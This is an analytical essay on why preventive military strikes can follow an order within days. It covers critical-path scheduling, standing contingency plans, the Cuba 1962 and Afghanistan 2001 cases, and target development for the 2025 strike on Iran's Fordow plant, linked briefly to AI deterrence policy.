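# Standing contingency plans, rehearsals and the speed of preventive strikes

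## What makes a preventive strike fast or slow

A preventive strike is an attack that a state launches to stop a rival from gaining a capability, usually a nuclear weapon. On 7 June 1981, for example, Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq because Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make a bomb. Some preventive strikes have followed a leader's order within hours or days, even when bombers had to fly from another continent. The common explanation is that most of the work was done before the order, when staffs wrote the plans, engineers studied the site and crews practised the attack.

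The speed of preventive strikes also matters for AI policy. Under the thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and the threat of sabotage deters such bids. Sabotage could conceivably include bombing data centers, but a state that needed six months to prepare might well strike too late.

### Preventive and preemptive strikes

A preemptive strike is an attack that a state launches to forestall an enemy attack it believes is imminent. The textbook example is Israel's air attack on Egyptian airfields on 5 June 1967, when Egyptian divisions were massed in the Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack.

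The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms once defined a similar pair of terms. It described a preemptive attack as one based on "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack, and a preventive war as one begun in the belief that conflict was inevitable, though not imminent, and that delay would carry more risk. The department dropped "preventive war" in April 2010, after its staff found no source document for the term, and "preemptive attack" in August 2011. The definition used here is based on a rival's capability rather than an expected war. It fits Osirak better than the old entry on preventive war does, because a state can want to keep a bomb out of a rival's hands without believing that war is inevitable.

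In everyday use, people confuse "preemptive" with "preventive". Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran*, an essay published in Monash University's magazine during the war of June 2025, said that Israel had "pre-emptively attacked" emerging nuclear threats, including Osirak. By the definitions above, those attacks were preventive. Governments have a motive to blur the line, because preemption is easier to justify legally. A panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan affirmed that states may defend themselves pre-emptively when an attack is "truly imminent", according to UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN*. The panel said that the Security Council might have to act earlier where terrorists and weapons of mass destruction were involved. The question of imminence arose on 22 June 2025, the morning after American bombers and a submarine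 attacked three Iranian nuclear sites, when a reporter reminded US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that US intelligence had concluded in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Hegseth replied that the programme itself was a threat and spoke of "collective self-defense", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025).

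A state that preempts has to move before its enemy does, with whatever it has ready at the time. A state planning a preventive strike can choose its date and spend years preparing, but it may still need to act quickly because opportunities close. Monash Lens listed several that Israel had in June 2025: Israeli raids had knocked out important Iranian air defences the year before, the fall of the Assad government in Syria had left the route open, and Iran was showing signs of restarting the missile production that Israel had disrupted in October 2024. Speed also helps preserve surprise, since a longer gap between the order and the attack gives the target more time to notice.

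### Decision time and execution time

The period before a strike has two parts. Decision time runs from a leader's first warning of the danger to the order to strike. Execution time runs from that order to the first weapon's impact. A state can be slow in one and fast in the other, and news reports often give a single figure without specifying which it measures.

Israel took a long time to decide to launch its June 2025 attack on Iran. According to Monash Lens, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu approved the plan in November 2024. Israel came close to carrying it out in April and again in May, but held back both times for reasons it did not disclose. The jets flew in the early hours of 13 June, about seven months after the approval. The military had finished its preparations by May, so for at least the last few weeks it was waiting only for a decision.

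The American attack that followed eight days later shows how hard it can be to say when an order was given. President Trump gave his approval in stages. While still at the G7 summit in Canada he told the Pentagon to begin final planning, according to Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025). On Tuesday 17 June he approved the strike plans but withheld a final order, in the Wall Street Journal's account, which appeared in To Vima's *Trump gave final go-ahead for Iran attack hours before bombs fell*. On Thursday the White House announced that he would decide within two weeks. On Friday afternoon, Axios reported, he gave Hegseth the green light to launch the B-2 bombers, which took off around midnight. On Saturday afternoon, as the aircraft neared the point where they would go silent, he gave the last go-ahead. The first bomb fell at 6:40 that evening, Washington time. (A submarine had fired cruise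 missiles at about five o'clock, but they landed after the first bombs.)

Execution time depends on which order it is counted from. It was under seven hours from Saturday's go-ahead, 25 to 31 hours from Friday's green light, about four days from Tuesday's approval, and about five days from the planning order at the summit. *Bluff and last-minute orders* (Kemp, 2025) quotes a senior White House official who placed the "final order" on Saturday, when the bombers were already in the air. That is accurate, but counting from then leaves out most of an 18-hour flight. The most useful starting point is the order that sends the striking force on its way, in this case Friday's. A leader can usually still call the aircraft back after that, and by the officials' account Trump was willing to.

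All of these times except the take-off and the impacts come from officials, most of them anonymous, who wanted the president to look decisive and had just deceived the press about his intentions. An Israeli official told Axios that Trump had decided before the two-week statement. A US official said Trump would have aborted at any minute if a diplomatic opening had appeared. Both could be right, but the end of decision time is known only to within a couple of days.

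The claims about preparation vary even more. On 22 June, in the briefing that Iran Watch transcribed, Hegseth spoke of "months and weeks" of positioning and preparation, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the operation had gone from strategic planning to global execution in "a matter of weeks". Four days later, the Pentagon's news service reported that the design of the bomb and the plans for Fordow, the buried enrichment plant that was the main target, had taken about 15 years (Lopez, 2025, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*). These statements need not conflict. Work on a target and a weapon can take 15 years, work on one particular operation can take weeks, and neither counts as execution time if it ends before the order. The Saturday order marks when the president let the last of the work go ahead.

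A later and much larger American attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026, with stated aims that included keeping Iran from ever having nuclear weapons. In the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine put the president's final order at 3:38 on Friday afternoon and the start of the operation at 1:15 the next morning, 9 hours and 37 minutes later. He said the military had spent 30 days moving aircraft, ships and supplies into the region, and months, in some cases years, planning against the same set of targets. A bomber takes about 18 hours to fly from the United States to Iran, so any bombers that made the trip either left before the final order or arrived well after the first weapons.

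A short execution time also lets a leader negotiate for longer before deciding. If an attack takes a day, the leader can keep negotiating until the day before. A White House official told Kemp that the president kept pursuing diplomacy in the week before the June 2025 strike while the Pentagon prepared the operation. The military used the decision time to do work it would otherwise have done after the order.

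### Execution time as a critical path

How long a strike takes after the order depends on which tasks are left and which of them must wait for others. Project managers have a standard tool for such problems, the critical path method, which engineers developed in the late 1950s to schedule large industrial projects. The US Government Accountability Office explains the method in its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015).

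If one task cannot begin until another ends, their durations add up. If two tasks can run at the same time and a third needs both, only the longer of the two counts toward the total. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks from start to finish, and it determines the earliest date the project can end, as GAO's *Ten Best Practices* explains. A task off that path has float, or slack, which is the amount of time it can slip before the end date moves.

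In the few hours after Caine's 3:38 order, air defence crews checked their systems, pilots rehearsed one last time, ground crews loaded the final weapons and two carrier groups moved toward their launching points. Doing these things in parallel rather than one after another shortened the wait.

Now take an imaginary strike on a hardened site. *All the numbers in this example are invented.* Studying the target takes 180 days. Matching a weapon to it takes another 30 and cannot start until the study is finished. Moving the forces into range takes 14 days and can go on alongside. The crews then rehearse for 10 days, which requires both a finished weapon and forces in place, and the flight takes 1 day. With nothing prepared, the time from order to impact is

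max(180 + 30, 14) + 10 + 1 = 221 days.

The 14 days of movement do not add to the total because they take place during the 210 days of study and weapon work. The table shows how the total changes when some of the work is complete before the order.

| Finished before the order | Study and weapon work left | Movement left | Rehearsal left | Flight | Order to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 210 days | 14 days | 10 days | 1 day | 221 days |
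| Forces moved, nothing else | 210 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 221 |
| Target study only | 30 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 41 |
| Study and weapon | 0 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 25 |
| Study, weapon and forces | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| All of these and the rehearsal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Preparation moves work from after the order to before it. This saves time only when the work lies on the longest chain of dependent tasks. In this example, a state that only moves its squadrons and ships into range beforehand still needs 221 days after the order, and it has spent money and perhaps alarmed its rival. Movement has 196 days of float, so the forces could leave home on day 196 without delaying the strike.

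The longest chain changes as the work gets done. Once the study and the weapon are finished, the 14-day deployment is the slowest task left, so completing it in advance saves all 14 days, though it saved nothing before. Finishing the 210 days of study and weapon work in advance saves only 196 days because the deployment still takes 14. The time any one preparation saves therefore depends on which others a military has already made, and it makes little sense to give a general figure for a forward base or a rehearsal.

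A military that has prepared nothing can still shorten the time between the order and the attack. GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists techniques such as "crashing" (adding people or money to a task), "fast tracking" (overlapping tasks that would ideally run in sequence) and cutting the scope of the job. Suppose that twice as many analysts could halve the target study to 90 days, and that crews could rehearse during the last 10 days of weapon work. The total would fall from 221 days to 121, which still leaves the attack four months away. GAO warns that both techniques can lower quality and that overlapping adds risk. Reducing scope can save more time. If the leader settles for a target that needs no long study or special weapon, the total is 14 + 10 + 1 = 25 days, the same as for a state that had already done the study and weapon work for the harder target. A fast strike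 is therefore not by itself proof of long preparation, because the target may have been easy.

The example is simpler than any real operation. It treats durations as known, when nobody can be sure how long it will take to understand a buried building. For uncertain durations, GAO recommends statistical simulation, which gives a level of confidence in a finishing date. The example also leaves out the work that has to be redone if a target changes after the engineers have studied it.

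### The claim to test

The claim is that advance preparation lets militaries act within days. It is almost trivially true that having fewer tasks left on the longest chain shortens the wait. But the claim could be false for real strikes, because it requires that the slow tasks were complete before the order and that the attack would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The American strike of June 2025 fits the bottom row of the table well. About a day passed between Friday's green light and the first bomb, and the aircraft spent nearly all of it waiting on the ground or flying.

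A quick strike by a force that had prepared little would count against the claim that preparation makes strikes faster. So would a set of fast strikes against soft targets or defences that had already collapsed, since the speed would then have another cause. Slow strikes are harder to interpret. When Israel waited seven months after approving its plan, the delay came at least partly from the decision to strike, and having a ready force did not shorten it. The claim therefore covers only execution time, and a case can count for or against it only once it is clear whether the delay came in the decision or the execution.

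## Standing contingency plans

A standing contingency plan is a military plan that a staff writes before a crisis and keeps up to date. In the United States, the combatant commands do most of this work. These are the headquarters that run military operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a field, such as nuclear forces. Washington orders some plans through classified guidance, and commanders write others for dangers they foresee in their regions, according to the Army War College's *Contingency Plans*.

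### What a plan contains

A plan starts from assumptions, which the staff cannot confirm but must treat as true to continue planning, for example that a neighbouring country will open its airspace. The objectives state what the attack must achieve, which might be to destroy a plant or only to stop it working for two years. Phases divide the operation into stages, typically a build-up, the attack and whatever follows. A list of forces names the squadrons, ships and ground units, and a movement schedule gives each one a date, a route and a place in the queue for transport. Command arrangements specify who gives orders to whom, which matters when bombers under one headquarters refuel from tankers under another.

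A plan may also offer leaders several options, such as a limited strike and a larger one. If a plan has only one version and the leader rejects it, the staff has to write a new one during the crisis. German leaders faced this problem in 1914, when their mobilisation plan had no version for a war against Russia alone.

### Levels of planning detail

Joint Publication 5-0 is the US armed forces' manual on joint planning, which involves more than one service. The current edition dates from 1 July 2025. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026) cites that edition, and the course, which is for mid-career officers, still teaches students to distinguish plans by their level of detail. The Army War College's summary of the four levels is older, so the current edition's wording may differ. The last column of the table is an inference from what each product contains.

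| Level | Product | What the staff has finished | What remains after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Several courses of action, often just a briefing or a memorandum | Choosing one, then nearly all the detailed planning |
| 2 | Base plan | The concept of the operation, the major forces, the concepts for supporting them and a rough timeline | The annexes (detailed sections on matters such as intelligence and supply) and the movement schedule |
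| 3 | Concept plan | A shortened operation plan, sometimes with a movement schedule | Expansion into a full plan or order, which may be considerable |
| 4 | Operation plan (OPLAN) | The full concept, all the annexes, the specific forces and a movement schedule | Updating the plan, issuing orders and moving the forces |

A commander's estimate lets a staff skip the first round of analysis, in which it works out what the problem is and what the military could do about it. A base plan also settles which approach to take and roughly how much force it needs, but neither document sets when a particular squadron leaves.

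The movement schedule, formally called time-phased force and deployment data, lists which units must arrive, where and in what order. It takes a long time to build because the units compete for the same ships, aircraft and ports, so one change can delay many of them. An operation plan also includes an estimate of when the forces will finish arriving, so even before a build-up is ordered, a leader knows roughly how long it would take.

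When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had a draft plan for defending Saudi Arabia but no completed schedule for deploying forces there. Staffs built one while units were already leaving, and transport planners struggled to match cargo with ships and aircraft. The first paratroopers still arrived within days of the president's order. The lack of a schedule mattered more for the heavy divisions, which needed weeks of shipping.

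Whichever of the four levels a plan reaches, forces still have to travel. A plan also does not provide a weapon that can destroy the target or permission to use another country's bases.

The imaginary strike in the previous section had no entry for writing a plan. Suppose that a staff needs 20 days to write one (again an invented number), that it can do so while analysts study the target, and that the forces cannot move until it finishes. If the 210 days of study and weapon work still lie ahead, having the plan in advance saves nothing, since writing and movement together take only 34 days. If the study and the weapon are ready, the total is

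20 + 14 + 10 + 1 = 45 days

without a plan and 25 days with one. A plan on the shelf therefore saves the most time for a state that has already done the slower work.

### Cuba, 1962

Readiness is a military's ability to carry out a planned strike within a stated number of hours or days. A detailed plan does not guarantee readiness, because the squadrons assigned to it may be short of spare parts or busy elsewhere, and the crews who studied it may have moved to other posts. Leaders can also get less readiness than they order. In 2010, Israel's military chief reportedly resisted a government order to prepare forces to strike Iran.

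The American plans for Cuba illustrate both written planning and military readiness. In February 1961 Admiral Robert Dennison, head of the US Atlantic Command, resumed planning for an invasion at the direction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The resulting plan, OPLAN 312-61, included an amphibious assault by a Marine brigade to seize the port of Havana, according to the Marine Corps Association's *U.S. Marines, Cuba, and the Invasion That Never Was*. That April, a landing by CIA-backed Cuban exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs. In a memorandum to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) then outlined a plan based on OPLAN 312-61 for overthrowing Fidel Castro's government with American forces.

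By 1962 staffs had split the work into separate plans for an air strike (OPLAN 312), an invasion to follow it (OPLAN 314) and an invasion with less time to prepare (OPLAN 316), according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. The two invasion plans called for a force roughly the size of the American one on D-Day, according to Defense Media Network, and differed mainly in how long mobilisation lasted and which forces it produced.

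OPLAN 314, for an invasion of Cuba, needed 18 days of preparation. OPLAN 316 allowed a faster invasion but with fewer troops. In April 1962 the Joint Chiefs considered what to do if Cuba executed 100 or more prisoners from the Bay of Pigs, and they judged the slower OPLAN 314 more prudent, according to notes on declassified papers hosted by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents.

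Forces began to move before anyone in Washington knew about the missiles in Cuba. On 1 October 1962 McNamara met the Joint Chiefs about Cuba, and the Atlantic Command then aimed to be fully ready for the air strike by 20 October. In the first week of October, commanders raised readiness for both invasion plans, began to stock bases in Florida and sent a fighter squadron to Key West. A U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later.

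They moved so early partly because Soviet arms shipments to the island were growing and partly because of Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign to bring down Castro. Defense Media Network gives October 1962 as the target date both for completing Mongoose and for carrying out one of the invasion plans. Kennedy had not approved an invasion, however, and a target date in a covert programme is weak evidence that he would have. The early start still helped him. On 21 October, five days after he first saw the evidence, he told the military to be ready to strike from the following morning.

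The invasion was further off. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended an air strike on Monday 29 October and an invasion seven days later, unless work on the missiles stopped at once. A Marine brigade that was to take part was only then leaving California and still had to pass through the Panama Canal. Weapons and Warfare also prints a memorandum in which the Chiefs reported an "optimum posture" for both operations, but it appears to date from mid-November, after weeks of further build-up. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, so nobody knows whether the forces would have kept to the timetable. The case is evidence about readiness, but the execution time is only an estimate by the people who would have had to meet it.

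### Afghanistan, 2001

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda, whose leaders lived in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban government, attacked New York and Washington. The United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days later, on 7 October. Central Command had options for limited strikes on al-Qaeda, largely with cruise missiles, but no ready plan for a campaign to overthrow the Taliban. The journalist Bob Woodward, who interviewed many participants, reported in *Bush at War* (2002) that General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, at first expected to need months to prepare a major assault.

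His staff took about ten days to produce a workable concept, which Franks presented to President Bush on 21 September. Its four phases were, in order, moving forces into the region and securing access, air strikes and special operations, larger ground operations, and stabilising the country. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered a large deployment of aircraft around 19 September, before the plan was complete. GAO calls this kind of overlap fast tracking. Counting from that deployment order, the wait was about 18 days.

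Other preparations probably took longer than writing the plan. The aircraft carrier *Enterprise* was leaving the region on 11 September and turned back, so the United States had strike aircraft nearby within days. But Afghanistan has no coast, so the carrier's aircraft had to cross Pakistan to reach it. Commanders also wanted rescue helicopters close enough to recover crews shot down in the north, which required a base in Central Asia. Rumsfeld was in Uzbekistan to settle the use of one on 5 October, two days before the bombing started. Political decisions also took up some of the 26 days, since Bush gave the Taliban a public ultimatum on 20 September and waited for the answer.

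A smaller attack could have come sooner. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, and by 2001 the military had more such options. Bush wanted a larger operation than the existing options offered.

Distance, access and warning time, as well as planning, help explain why US forces were ready in under a week in 1962 but took almost four weeks to start bombing in 2001. The United States had a plan for Cuba and none for Afghanistan, but Cuba is also 90 miles from Florida, and reaching it required no foreign permission. The forces had also received about two weeks' notice before the 1962 crisis began. A finished plan for Afghanistan would have saved Franks's staff perhaps ten days of work. How much earlier the bombing could have started depends on whether anyone had arranged the bases, though a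 good plan would at least have identified the need for one in Central Asia before the crisis.

### What a plan is worth when it fails

Sceptics of contingency planning point out that plans rest on assumptions, and that a real crisis usually breaks some of them. In October 1962, for example, American intelligence estimated that there were around 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. There were about 42,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not learn about in full until decades later. An invasion under OPLAN 316 might still have started on schedule, but it would have met a far more dangerous enemy than its planners expected, leading to more deaths and possibly a nuclear war.

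Other broken assumptions do threaten the timetable. The American plan for invading Iraq in 2003 called for the 4th Infantry Division to attack from the north through Turkey. On 1 March Turkey's parliament refused to allow it, while ships carrying the division's equipment waited offshore. The invasion began on 20 March without the division, which followed later through Kuwait. It could go ahead because the main force in the south did not depend on the division. A refusal like Turkey's would stop a strike that had only one route to a single target.

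The movement schedule is the most detailed part of a plan and the first to go out of date. A commander's estimate may stay useful for years because it contains little about particular units, but a schedule needs revision whenever a squadron changes its aircraft or a port closes. A state that keeps a full operation plan current has to do this work every year.

The other objection is that staffs can write or adapt a plan quickly when they need one. For Afghanistan, a staff with no campaign plan produced a usable one in about ten days. General Caine said that the June 2025 operation against Iran went from strategic planning to execution in weeks. That operation, however, drew on years of earlier work. In peacetime the Pentagon traditionally took about two years to complete a full operation plan, and in 2005 it set out to halve that. Having such a plan ready saves only the time the staff would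 have needed in the crisis, which may be a week or two rather than two years.

The objection is strongest for operations that use familiar weapons and can tolerate some improvisation, and weaker where a plan needs facts that no staff can produce in ten days. The Afghan campaign relied on local forces already fighting the Taliban and on CIA officers who had known some of those forces' leaders for years. Franks's planners could write quickly partly because this groundwork already existed. If they had needed to plan an attack on a building that no one had studied, they would still have been waiting for intelligence after they finished the document.

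Defenders of planning reply that the work has value even if the plan itself is discarded. President Eisenhower said in a 1957 speech, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way the planners imagined. One practical reason to think he was right is that much of the material in a plan, including distances, fuel needs and port capacity, still applies when the scenario changes. Another is that planning shows which tasks will take longest, so a government can start them years before it needs them done.

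Some evidence for this comes from the years between the world wars, when the US Army and Navy prepared a series of plans that used a colour for each possible enemy. Many of the plans proved irrelevant, including one for a war centred on Canada. But the work on Japan and Germany sped up both mobilisation and the writing of campaign plans in the Second World War, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's summary of a book by the historian Henry Gole.

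That is a historian's judgment with no measurement behind it, because nobody can observe how long the same army would have taken without the colour plans. The United States also had more than two years between the outbreak of war in Europe and the attack on Pearl Harbor, much longer than a preventive strike normally allows. The Cuba plans are more relevant to preventive strikes. By October 1962 the staff had spent about 20 months revising them for a war against Castro, but no early version was a plan for destroying ballistic missile sites. Officers added those sites to the air strike's targets within days. Even so, the general who would have run the attack told Kennedy on 21 October that it would probably not destroy every known missile.

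War Plan Orange, the plan for war with Japan, may be the strongest example of planning that remained useful after the original plan was abandoned. Early versions had the fleet cross the Pacific to relieve the Philippines soon after war broke out, an idea the Navy later gave up. But planners could see that any route to Japan ran through defended islands, and the Marine Corps spent much of the 1930s working out how to land on them.

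## Studying the target and building a weapon for it

Target development is the intelligence and engineering work that turns a known site into one a military can attack with a predictable effect. It includes finding out which room in a building matters and whether any bomb would reach it. A staff can write a complete plan for bombing the building without knowing either. In the imaginary strike on a hardened site, studying the target and matching a weapon to it took 210 of the 221 days between order and impact. In real cases this work has taken from a few weeks to more than 15 years, though the longest effort may have gone on for longer than necessary.

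### From a known site to a usable target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' targeting manual, divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap. It uses "target development" for only one of them and places the choice of weapon in the next. The broader definition above covers both phases, because a strike on a difficult target has to wait for both. A newer edition has replaced the 2018 manual, so some details may differ today.

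Once a site is found, analysts have to work out what it does and how it fits into a larger system. They begin with the system, such as an air defence network, and divide it into components, such as radar sites and airfields. An airfield in turn consists of runways, fuel stores, munitions and so on. At each level they look for the part the enemy could least do without, and then for a way to damage it.

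How much a part matters depends partly on what the manual calls recuperation, the time and cost of getting a target working again. Recuperation is especially important in a preventive strike, because destroying a plant that takes eight months to rebuild delays the enemy by about eight months. Another factor is depth, the delay between damage to a target and the effect on the finished output. An army with a year's supply of shells in store could lose its shell factory and not run short for a year.

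The target's physical strength, spare capacity and reserves also affect how easily an attack can stop it from working, as does the time the enemy would need to move the work elsewhere. A uranium enrichment plant is a difficult target because the uranium it has already processed is a reserve, and trucks can carry it away before the bombers arrive.

Analysts keep what they learn in an electronic target folder and then choose aimpoints. For a bomb, an aimpoint is a precisely measured position that includes height or depth. The next step, "weaponeering", is working out how many weapons of a given type would produce the desired damage. The calculation uses the target's size, shape and hardness, and details such as the bomb's angle of fall. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that small changes in circumstances can make these estimates inaccurate. The estimates also exclude the chance that the aircraft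 never arrives, which planners calculate separately.

For every weapon they consider, planners also estimate the harm to civilians and nearby property. This estimate is only one factor in the decision. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the defense secretary or the president decides. Targets that could release radioactive or chemical material, which would include many nuclear sites, may also need approval at that level.

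A validation board then checks that attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise throughout. A separate no-strike list covers places such as hospitals, schools and the embassies of countries that are not in the fight. These checks concern what the forces may attack, and how, once the leader has decided to fight. They do not settle whether a state may lawfully start a preventive war.

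All of this work can go out of date. American regional commands keep databases of targets for their contingency plans and are supposed to revise the entries as sites change. In a crisis they may shorten the analysis, but they still need enough intelligence to meet the legal and operational requirements. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported that the Pentagon, in a 2016 manual on the subject, acknowledged that carelessness could have "negative strategic repercussions". In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the American account, the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, and intelligence officers had the wrong address for it.

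### Fordow

Iran began work on the Fordow enrichment plant in 2006, according to experts cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘15 Years of Incredible Work’*. Enrichment plants use fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactor fuel and, at higher concentrations, in bombs. The builders tunnelled into a mountain about 60 miles south of Tehran, and the plant is thought to have started enriching uranium in late 2011.

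Serious American study of the site began in 2009, when an officer of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) went to a vault and saw photographs and secret intelligence about a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. DTRA counters weapons of mass destruction and specialises in deeply buried targets. The officer's superiors told him to study the project, and a colleague soon joined him. General Caine told their story at a Pentagon briefing on 26 June 2025, and DTRA published a rough transcript as *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025).

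The two officers followed this one target for more than 15 years. They studied the geology and watched the Iranians dig. They tracked the discarded rock, the building materials and where those came from, the shafts, the electrical and ventilation systems, and the equipment going in and out. Some of this evidence is available only during construction. The amount of rock removed gives a rough idea of the space inside, and a roof may later hide an open shaft.

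At the briefing, Caine showed an image of Fordow, dated June 2008, with three holes in the ground: a main exhaust shaft and a ventilation shaft on either side of it. According to The Washington Times (2025), DTRA's analysts noticed the holes that June, but in Caine's account the first officer did not see the site until 2009. More likely, the image dates from 2008 and the officers studied it later. If so, someone had photographed the shafts before anyone at DTRA needed the image.

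Caine said the officers concluded that the United States had no weapon that could adequately strike the plant. The bomb that eventually struck it was the GBU-57, or Massive Ordnance Penetrator. It weighs 30,000 pounds and consists of explosive in a heavy steel case, with a fuse that crews can set for each bomb. Only the B-2 stealth bomber carries it in combat. Engineers fired hundreds of test shots and dropped many full-sized bombs on realistic targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the video Caine showed came from a test in December 2020. Caine also claimed that early in the programme, its modelling used more supercomputer time than any other project in the country, but no independent source has confirmed this.

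The fuse setting determines how deep the bomb goes before it explodes. Caine said that the bombs would travel down the shafts at more than 1,000 feet per second. At 1,000 feet per second, a fuse that fires ten milliseconds late sets off the bomb about ten feet too deep, which could put the blast below the intended room. Planners gave each bomb its own impact angle, heading and fuse setting, all of which depend on knowing where the rooms are.

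The ventilation shafts gave the bombs a route past the rock. Outside experts commonly put the enrichment halls 80 to 90 metres (260 to 300 feet) underground, while the magazine gives the bomb's estimated reach as 200 feet. If both estimates are roughly right, a single bomb going through solid rock would have stopped short of the halls. Planners aimed six bombs at each of the two shafts so that most would fall into the complex and explode there. The blast and pressure would then travel through the open tunnels and wreck the equipment.

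In the days before the attack, Iran covered the shafts with concrete. American planners learned the dimensions of the caps and assigned the first bomb at each shaft to break through. The next four were to go down the shaft, and the sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. Planners did not need to repeat the study, because the shafts and the rooms below had not moved. If Iran had instead moved the centrifuges to a new tunnel, much of the earlier work would have been useless.

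Some simple arithmetic shows what a spare bomb is worth. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each bomb works 95 percent of the time, that failures are independent and that the plan needs five good bombs at each shaft. With exactly five bombs, the chance of success at one shaft is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent.

With six bombs, of which any five will do, it is

0.95⁶ + 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 97 percent.

The spare raises the chance for both shafts together from about 60 percent to about 94 percent. It also means planners must have more bombs, and therefore more bombers, ready.

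On 22 June 2025, Iranian time, seven B-2s dropped 14 of the bombs, 12 on Fordow and two on the Natanz enrichment plant. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers and launched about 30 weapons at Iranian air defences. About 125 aircraft took part, including tankers.

DTRA studied Fordow for 15 years, but the minimum time needed to prepare an attack could have been much shorter. Nobody ordered the strike for most of that period, so there was no reason to stop improving the plan. An attack in 2015 would have used a less refined bomb and perhaps had worse odds of success. The public evidence doesn't show how early the United States could have accepted those odds.

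### The official story about the bomb

Caine's account suggests that the two officers found a target that no existing weapon could destroy and then began creating a weapon that could. Lopez's report for the Pentagon's news service gives the same impression.

The bomb must originally have had a broader purpose than destroying Fordow. The Air Force and DTRA began developing it in 2004, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That was about two years before Iran started work on Fordow and five years before the first officer saw the photographs. North Korea, for instance, had long put military facilities underground. In 2009 the Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move money to the bomb, citing an urgent need, and said that the commands for the Pacific and the Middle East both supported it.

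Much of the official story can still be true. In 2009 the bomb was still in development, so an officer asking what could destroy Fordow would have been told that nothing available was good enough. Later testing and changes to the bomb may have been largely for Fordow. In January 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon doubted whether the bomb could reach Iran's most protected facilities and wanted money to improve it, and in 2013 it reported on a redesigned version.

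The GBU-57 is best described as a general weapon for deeply buried sites that engineers adapted to one of them, Fordow. It still counts as purpose-built, since that term covers weapons modified for a narrow class of targets. The difference matters for estimating development time, because the Fordow team inherited five years of work on a very large bomb and might have needed much longer without it. A state can begin the slowest part of the work before it knows which site it will want to attack.

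### What the strike did to Fordow

Target development is meant to make the effect of an attack predictable, so the damage shows how well it was done. Caine said that the bombs at Fordow had hit where they were supposed to and exploded as designed, and that crews in the trailing jets had seen the first explosions. But a bomb can hit its aimpoint and still do less damage than expected. Caine also said that the military leaves damage assessment to the intelligence agencies so that it doesn't grade its own work.

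Estimates of the damage differed widely. An early report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, indicated that the attack might have set Iran's programme back by only a few months. Hegseth denounced the coverage of the leaked report and said someone had released it to make the strike look like a failure, according to The Washington Times. Lopez wrote that the bombs had destroyed the facilities and set Iran back by years. In early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the setback at one to two years.

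On 10 July a senior defense official said that the intelligence agencies were still compiling the full damage assessment, according to *Defense Agency Contributed Toward Operation Midnight Hammer Success* (Vergun, 2025). A photo caption on the article said only that the operation had "significantly damaged" the three sites. Two weeks earlier, Hegseth had made a stronger claim, speaking of obliteration.

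Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said soon after the strike that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working. Even so, the programme could lose only months if Iran has other centrifuges and enough enriched uranium to continue elsewhere. Satellite images showed trucks outside Fordow before the attack, and outside experts feared that Iran was removing uranium or equipment. Hegseth said he had no information that it had moved any uranium.

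By early 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not returned to the plant. The larger American attack that February makes it harder to isolate the effects of the June 2025 strike. The public evidence supports a fairly confident judgment that the June strike stopped enrichment at Fordow, but not a precise estimate of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The two DTRA officers could study the tunnels for years without learning where Iran would take its uranium.

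### The GBU-28

The United States built a different bunker bomb in weeks. When the air war against Iraq began on 17 January 1991, American aircraft carried 2,000-pound penetrating bombs, which proved too weak for the deepest Iraqi command bunkers. About a week later the Air Force asked industry for ideas. Engineers proposed a longer, heavier bomb and made its case from surplus barrels of the Army's eight-inch howitzers. The barrels were already strong, narrow and about the right shape. The engineers adapted a laser guidance system from an existing bomb.

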